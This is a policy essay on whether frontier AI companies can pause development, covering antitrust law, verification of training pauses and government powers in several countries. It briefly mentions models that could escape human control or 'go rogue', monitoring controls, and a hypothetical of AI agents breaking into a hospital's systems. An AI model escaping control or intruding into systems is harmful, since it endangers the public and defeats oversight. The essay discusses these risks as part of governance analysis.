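An agreement to slow down can also survive one company's refusal to join if that company is far enough behind. If Meta were a year behind, the leaders could give up most of a year before it overtook them, but if it had drawn level, they could give up almost no time without losing first place. Meta's progress has therefore reduced, but not eliminated, the time that other companies can safely give up by voluntary agreement. Amodei, Altman and Brockman still published new plans for limiting progress in November, and Amodei's was for legislation that would bind Meta too.

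### What a lone pause can still do

A leading company can use part of its lead to work on safety. Anthropic's remaining duty to delay requires this, and it is consistent with the race model, in which the leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. The delay helps if it ends before rivals catch up and somebody uses the time well. For example, by the time rivals matched Mythos Preview, software maintainers had fixed some of the flaws it had found.

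A company can't easily measure its own lead. Anthropic admits in version 3.0 that it will often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applies. While it is ahead, it must delay only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close. Rivals keep their unreleased models secret, so a company in doubt can always conclude that one of them may be about to pass it.

A company's example can also lead its competitors to follow, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". In his November essay, he describes how this can happen through hiring. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that this also works for a company that is not in the lead, though less strongly. If he is right, part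 of the competitive objection is backwards, because a reputation for caution attracts staff.

There is some evidence for his view. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its own, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such documents. Altman also promised to admit embedded evaluators soon after Amodei did.

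The practices that spread in these cases required fairly little sacrifice, since a company can write a framework or give six outsiders a desk and still sell its best model. Practices that required more sacrifice have spread less well. For example, no leading rival fully joined OpenAI's training pauses. Bad examples can also spread, and thezvi asked why anyone else should commit to pausing if Anthropic could not.

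The last reply is moral. A company that expects to cause grave harm cannot justify it by saying that a rival would cause it anyway, just as an arsonist is not excused because someone else was ready to set the fire. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a harder case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic colleague will take it. If only the consequences count, George should accept and work slowly. Williams thought this reasoning neglected the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves.

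Many people at safety-minded AI companies have in effect taken George's job, believing that they will do it more carefully than whoever would replace them. They may be right, but this justifies taking part only as long as they really are more careful. A company that matches its least cautious rival loses that justification. And even if the moral reply persuades a company not to release a model, it cannot protect anyone from the model a rival releases the following month.

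Whether another company will release anyway depends partly on the companies making that prediction. Each of five companies may say that it must release because the other four will. All five can be sincere, and each can point to the others as proof, but any of them might have waited if it had expected the rest to wait.

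## Competition law, verification and government power in a joint pause

Companies willing to hold back a model if their rivals did the same could agree to do so. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly promised to slow down. Within a week, subscribers had sued them, along with Google and Elon Musk's AI business SpaceXAI, alleging that they had made an illegal agreement. Even if competition law allowed a joint pause, the companies would need a way to check on one another, and only governments could bind a company that refused to join.

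### Why an agreement to delay products may be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust (competition) law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, meaning regardless of the reasons for them. Agreements to limit output usually fall into this group. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) points out that a joint pause has the same form, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

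An agreement to delay releases can hurt customers even if no company raises its prices. Suppose two companies each plan to release a better model in March but agree to wait until September. Their subscribers pay full price for the older models for another six months, and neither company risks losing them to the other's new model.

Car makers have been accused of using agreements like a joint pause to hold back improvements that would have protected the public. In 1969 the US Justice Department alleged that American manufacturers had conspired for years to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. European law expressly forbids agreements that limit technical development, so an American waiver would not protect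 a joint pause in Europe.

Safety has also failed as a defence. An association of engineers banned competitive bidding, arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court called that argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, and the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise.

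Courts do make some allowances for agreements between competitors. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on output because sports teams cannot compete without agreeing on some rules, but it still struck the limit down. AI companies would find that argument harder to make, since they already sell models without agreeing on a schedule. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed safety test, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from the companies.

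Companies that join a pause could face large damages if a court finds that it violated antitrust law, because private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. If a slowdown deprived 20 million subscribers of $5 a month in value for six months, their losses would be $600 million and the award $1.8 billion. State attorneys general can sue too, even if federal officials have decided not to.

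### Coordinated pausing

The best-developed plan for a joint pause is the coordinated pausing scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
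5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that the developers defined in advance.

Suppose one company's model proves able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. That company would stop developing the model, and its rivals would stop developing any model likely to have the same ability. They could all continue unrelated work. The pause proposed in the 2023 open letter, by contrast, would have stopped all the most advanced training whether or not anyone had found a fault.

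Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise the scheme. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves.

| Version | How a pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers promise one another to pause after a failed test | High, with a danger of automatic condemnation |
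| Shared auditor | Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate |
| Legal requirement | A law obliges developers to pause | Low, because they are obeying the law |

The shared auditor keeps the companies from negotiating with one another directly. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's product, so a court could treat the separate contracts as a single agreement. Felstead notes that the features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments and penalties for leaving, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. A company can reduce its legal risk by making a vaguer promise, but its rivals then have less reason to rely on that promise.

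The scheme also gives companies some bad incentives. A developer about to launch a product will want to argue that its model is not "similar" to the one that failed. A company that has fallen behind might welcome a failure that stops everyone ahead of it. An independent auditor would help with both problems if it, rather than the companies, decided which models a pause covered.

### What official permission would do

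Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. They can also ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for antitrust, for an advisory opinion. Neither prevents customers or states from suing. General guidance does not prevent this either, though a judge may find it persuasive. Only Congress can create an exemption that also protects companies from private lawsuits.

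In 2000 the agencies issued general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, since withdrawn, which included "safety zones" for arrangements they were unlikely to challenge. Early in 2026 they opened an inquiry into possible new guidelines and took comments until 24 April, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Felstead reports that several commenters asked the agencies to protect cooperation on safety between AI laboratories.

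The uncertainty also affects much smaller forms of cooperation than a pause. Just Security describes in-house lawyers who cannot clear researchers to contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. Business reviews and advisory opinions often take months, and a company may release its next model in that time.

The agencies can act faster in an emergency. In March 2020 they promised to answer covid-19 requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information, and the Justice Department soon cleared medical suppliers to work together on protective equipment. But those companies wanted to increase the supply of something hospitals lacked. Antitrust officials would find it much harder to approve a pause, because AI companies would be asking to supply less, at least for a while.

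### Requests and refusals since September 2026

When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, he wrote that companies would need a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations and that government mediation would help. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day, Chris Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

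The government's first public response was unfriendly. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He argued that the regulations would keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing companies cooperate. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic.

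Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on 18 September. The proposed class action, also covered in AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), seeks triple damages and an order against the slowdown. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They rely almost entirely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan writes that they treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent.

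The defendants can reply that companies may respond to the same danger without agreeing to anything. Courts require more than similar behaviour to prove an agreement, and OpenAI made its September training pause alone. The case against OpenAI and Anthropic looks stronger than the case against Musk's company, because Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but did not make a similar commitment (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Google's chief AI executive, Demis Hassabis, did not make one either, although Google DeepMind took part in the discussions that Lehane confirmed.

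According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, by October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the administration had dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their businesses from competitors. The request went well beyond the waiver for safety conversations that Amodei had asked for in September. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the exemption request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

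In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of a group of antitrust specialists, who were more sympathetic to guidance than to an exemption. Most thought existing law could distinguish real safety work from a cartel, though many wanted the agencies to explain how. One warned that industries have a long history of agreeing on anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another doubted that antitrust officials had the expertise to weigh safety against competition, and feared that other social goals would soon be used as excuses too. At least one contributor was open to an exemption, because explicit coordination without one could be a slippery slope.

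### A bill that would allow joint delays

U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had already proposed an exemption from competition law on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Their Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), is mostly about sharing information on threats, but one clause would also let companies agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI to reduce certain security risks. These risks include help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and self-improvement that makes either more likely.

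The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before they began, describing the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need its approval. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial" part of the agreement served another purpose. The exemption would help a company win in court but would not prevent a long lawsuit. A slowdown would protect the leading companies' position even if their fears were sincere, so a plaintiff could also argue that this was their motive.

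The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase overall danger, for example by letting a less careful developer get ahead. The bill does not expressly require the companies to state what would end their pause. It would also keep their notices from the public, so customers might not know that rivals had agreed to delay a product. A joint pause that depends on public trust would need to be more open.

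The sponsors presented the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), the announcement, omits the delay clause, and most of the supporters it quotes praise the sharing of information about threats. Their support for the bill is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a joint halt to training.

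*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But as of September, Congress had still enacted no exemption, according to the plaintiffs in *Buist*.

### How outsiders could tell that a company has stopped

In June, Anthropic offered to pause if rival companies in several countries also stopped under the same conditions and each company could confirm that the others had stopped. How hard this is to confirm depends on what the companies stop.

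OpenAI's decisions in September show that a pause on releases is easier to verify than a pause on training. Three days after pausing training, the company said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Any subscriber could check whether the model had appeared in ChatGPT or the API, but nobody outside OpenAI could check whether its computers were still training the model's successor.

A company can still cheat on a release halt, for example by giving a new model to a few customers under confidentiality agreements or offering it under an older model's name. Testers can look for a swapped model by sending the same difficult questions every week and watching for a sudden improvement. Customers and rivals may also notice a secret release, because it is worth little to the company unless people use it.

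Companies train AI models on the same kinds of chips they use to answer customers' questions, so satellite pictures or electricity bills can show only that the chips are running, not whether they are being used for training. To verify a training pause, inspectors would need to know where a company's chips are, including any it rents, and what the company is using them for.

Suppose a company has a million chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, and promises to use them only to serve its customers, but secretly diverts 5% of them to training. Those 50,000 chips could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California's law on frontier models, in about 58 days. An inspector who measured the company's total electricity use with an error of more than 5% could easily miss the diversion.

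Random checks of individual chips would work much better. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the weights in their memory, and that developers keep records of each training run. Inspectors could then examine a sample of chips and repeat part of a run to check the records. If a secret run uses 5% of the chips, the chance of finding at least one of them in a random sample of 60 is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%. The method requires saved copies that developers cannot falsify and a complete list of chips, so governments would have to track chips from the factory onwards.

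Reinforcement learning makes inspection harder because much of the computing goes into generating answers, just as it does when a model serves customers. To tell training from customer use, an inspector would have to examine what happens to the answers afterwards.

| Promise | What outsiders need to observe | An easy way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Release halt | Which models customers can use | Give secret access to a few firms |
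| Training pause | All large groups of chips and the work they do | Train in an undeclared data centre |
| Pacing | How quickly the best internal models improve, and why | Hide the best model or save up new methods |

To verify pacing, inspectors have to measure a company's best unreleased models repeatedly and watch for better training methods, which may leave no trace in a data centre until someone uses them. Embedded evaluators can learn much more than outside inspectors, but only where the company gives them access.

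Verification can also create legal problems, because a company that shows rivals its training schedule gives them the information a cartel would want. An independent inspector could instead see the schedule and report only whether the company had kept its promise. This would limit what competitors learn, but it would not make an illegal agreement legal.

### What the US government can stop

A government could avoid the antitrust problem by ordering a pause itself. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. But no American law written for frontier AI gives federal officials a general power to stop a model.

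The executive order of June 2026 created only a voluntary review of up to 30 days. If the tests go badly, federal agencies can warn the developer but cannot forbid the release. The review could still help a joint pause by giving several companies the same independent test results, even if each decided for itself what to do.

Officials can also use export controls, as they did against two Anthropic models that month. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which probably explains why the directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Export controls let the government act quickly, but Congress did not design them as a safety test.

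On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies should set up:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from entering other systems in unintended ways.
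- A separate internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

These controls apply to training as well as release. Meta signed the accord, although Zuckerberg had rejected a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and none of the four layers lets an outsider stop a release. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and a presidential signature does not exempt those meetings from antitrust law.

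The signatories disagreed about what should follow. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) quotes Amodei telling reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord allows for later laws. In November, Amodei cited it as support for admitting outside evaluators across the industry, shortly before he set out his own principles for legislation.

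Congress has not passed that legislation. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, Lau and colleagues report. In October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). A kill switch would be used after a model had misbehaved, so it would not replace testing before release.

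### Powers in the states, Europe and China

State legislators have come closer to banning unsafe releases. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but later amendments removed it. The laws both states enacted rely mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. In September 2026 California added systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors. These systems could provide the qualified testers a future approval system would need.

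Florida is asking the courts to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, Lau and colleagues report. Such an order would affect development as well as sales, but it would bind only OpenAI, leaving its competitors free to continue.

The European Union has the clearest power to remove a general-purpose model from sale. Its AI Act does not require a licence before release, but the European Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it before requesting a restriction, withdrawal or recall. A developer that fails to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be about $2 billion for a company with revenue of $65 billion. The Commission gained these enforcement powers in August 2026. It can keep a model off the European market, but the developer can still sell it elsewhere.

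China checks many AI products before the public can use them. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. Technical guidance from 2024 calls for companies to test the service on at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from a larger set, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Much of the test concerns political content, including anything that might undermine the state. Passing it is therefore poor evidence that a model will stay under human control, but the requirement shows that China's government is willing to make companies wait.

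| Government | Before release | After release | During training |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary federal tests for up to 30 days | Export controls in some cases | No dedicated power to order a halt |
| European Union | Safety duties but no licence | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Developers must report models that will pass a computing threshold |
| China | Compulsory assessment of many public services | Officials can suspend a service | The public-launch assessment does not apply |

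The Chinese rules exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. Chinese officials, like those in Europe and the United States, therefore have much more control over public release than over training and internal use, where the intrusions of 2026 took place.

### Sacks's objection to approval

David Sacks objects that if developers needed the government's approval, their models would wait in a queue while China moved ahead. The wait could be much longer than the test. Suppose an agency can review two models a month and companies submit three. The backlog grows by one model each month, so after a year a new submission has twelve models ahead of it and waits six months for its review to begin. American drug applications were once delayed in the same way because the FDA had too few reviewers.

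Supporters of approval can answer most of this by limiting what the agency reviews. If it reviewed only models substantially more capable than those already on sale, a handful of companies would submit a few models each year. The agency could also have a deadline, as in American merger law, where companies notify the government and can usually complete their deal after 30 days unless officials ask for more information. But an automatic deadline would let a dangerous model through if the agency was overloaded, so Congress would still have to pay for enough staff.

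The effect on the race with China depends on whether a pause stops releases or training. A 30-day review would last about a third as long as the leaders' 93-day lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the developer could keep training during it, so its technical lead might hardly shrink. A six-month training pause would be a far greater handicap. Sacks's objection is therefore strong against a long or open-ended halt to training but fairly weak against a short review of a few models.

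Chinese companies also face an assessment at home before a public launch, so American companies would not be the only ones waiting. But China's system tests mainly for different dangers, and officials can speed up an assessment when they want a national company to succeed. Chinese developers also publish many of their models' weights, which Americans can download without waiting for any American agency.

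### Whether China would stop

Opponents of a pause have often said that China would keep developing AI anyway, and China does have good reasons to refuse a pause. If both countries stopped now, the United States would keep its lead, and American export controls would continue to restrict China's supply of advanced chips. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping those controls, which protect the American lead but make an agreement less attractive to China.

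Chinese officials have taken the danger more seriously than this argument implies. In 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In November 2026 its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of a system. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. None of this commits a Chinese company to stop training, and the government heavily supports the country's AI industry. But publishing such warnings in the party's own journal has at least given Chinese officials room to negotiate.

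After a summit with China in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed the steps towards a hotline in his November essay. A hotline would not oblige either country to delay a model, but it would be useful in an emergency. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computer systems, for example, the US government could explain what had happened before China treated it as an attack.

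Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said AI should stay under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. The published results of the two summits therefore include a channel for discussing incidents and a general principle about human control, but no training limits, pre-release tests or inspections.

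The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, before they agreed on limits. Less than two months later, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect most of those tests from outside the other's territory. The treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to detect, because the countries could not agree on inspections. An AI release is much easier to observe from abroad than a training run, so a joint commitment on releases would be easier to reach first.
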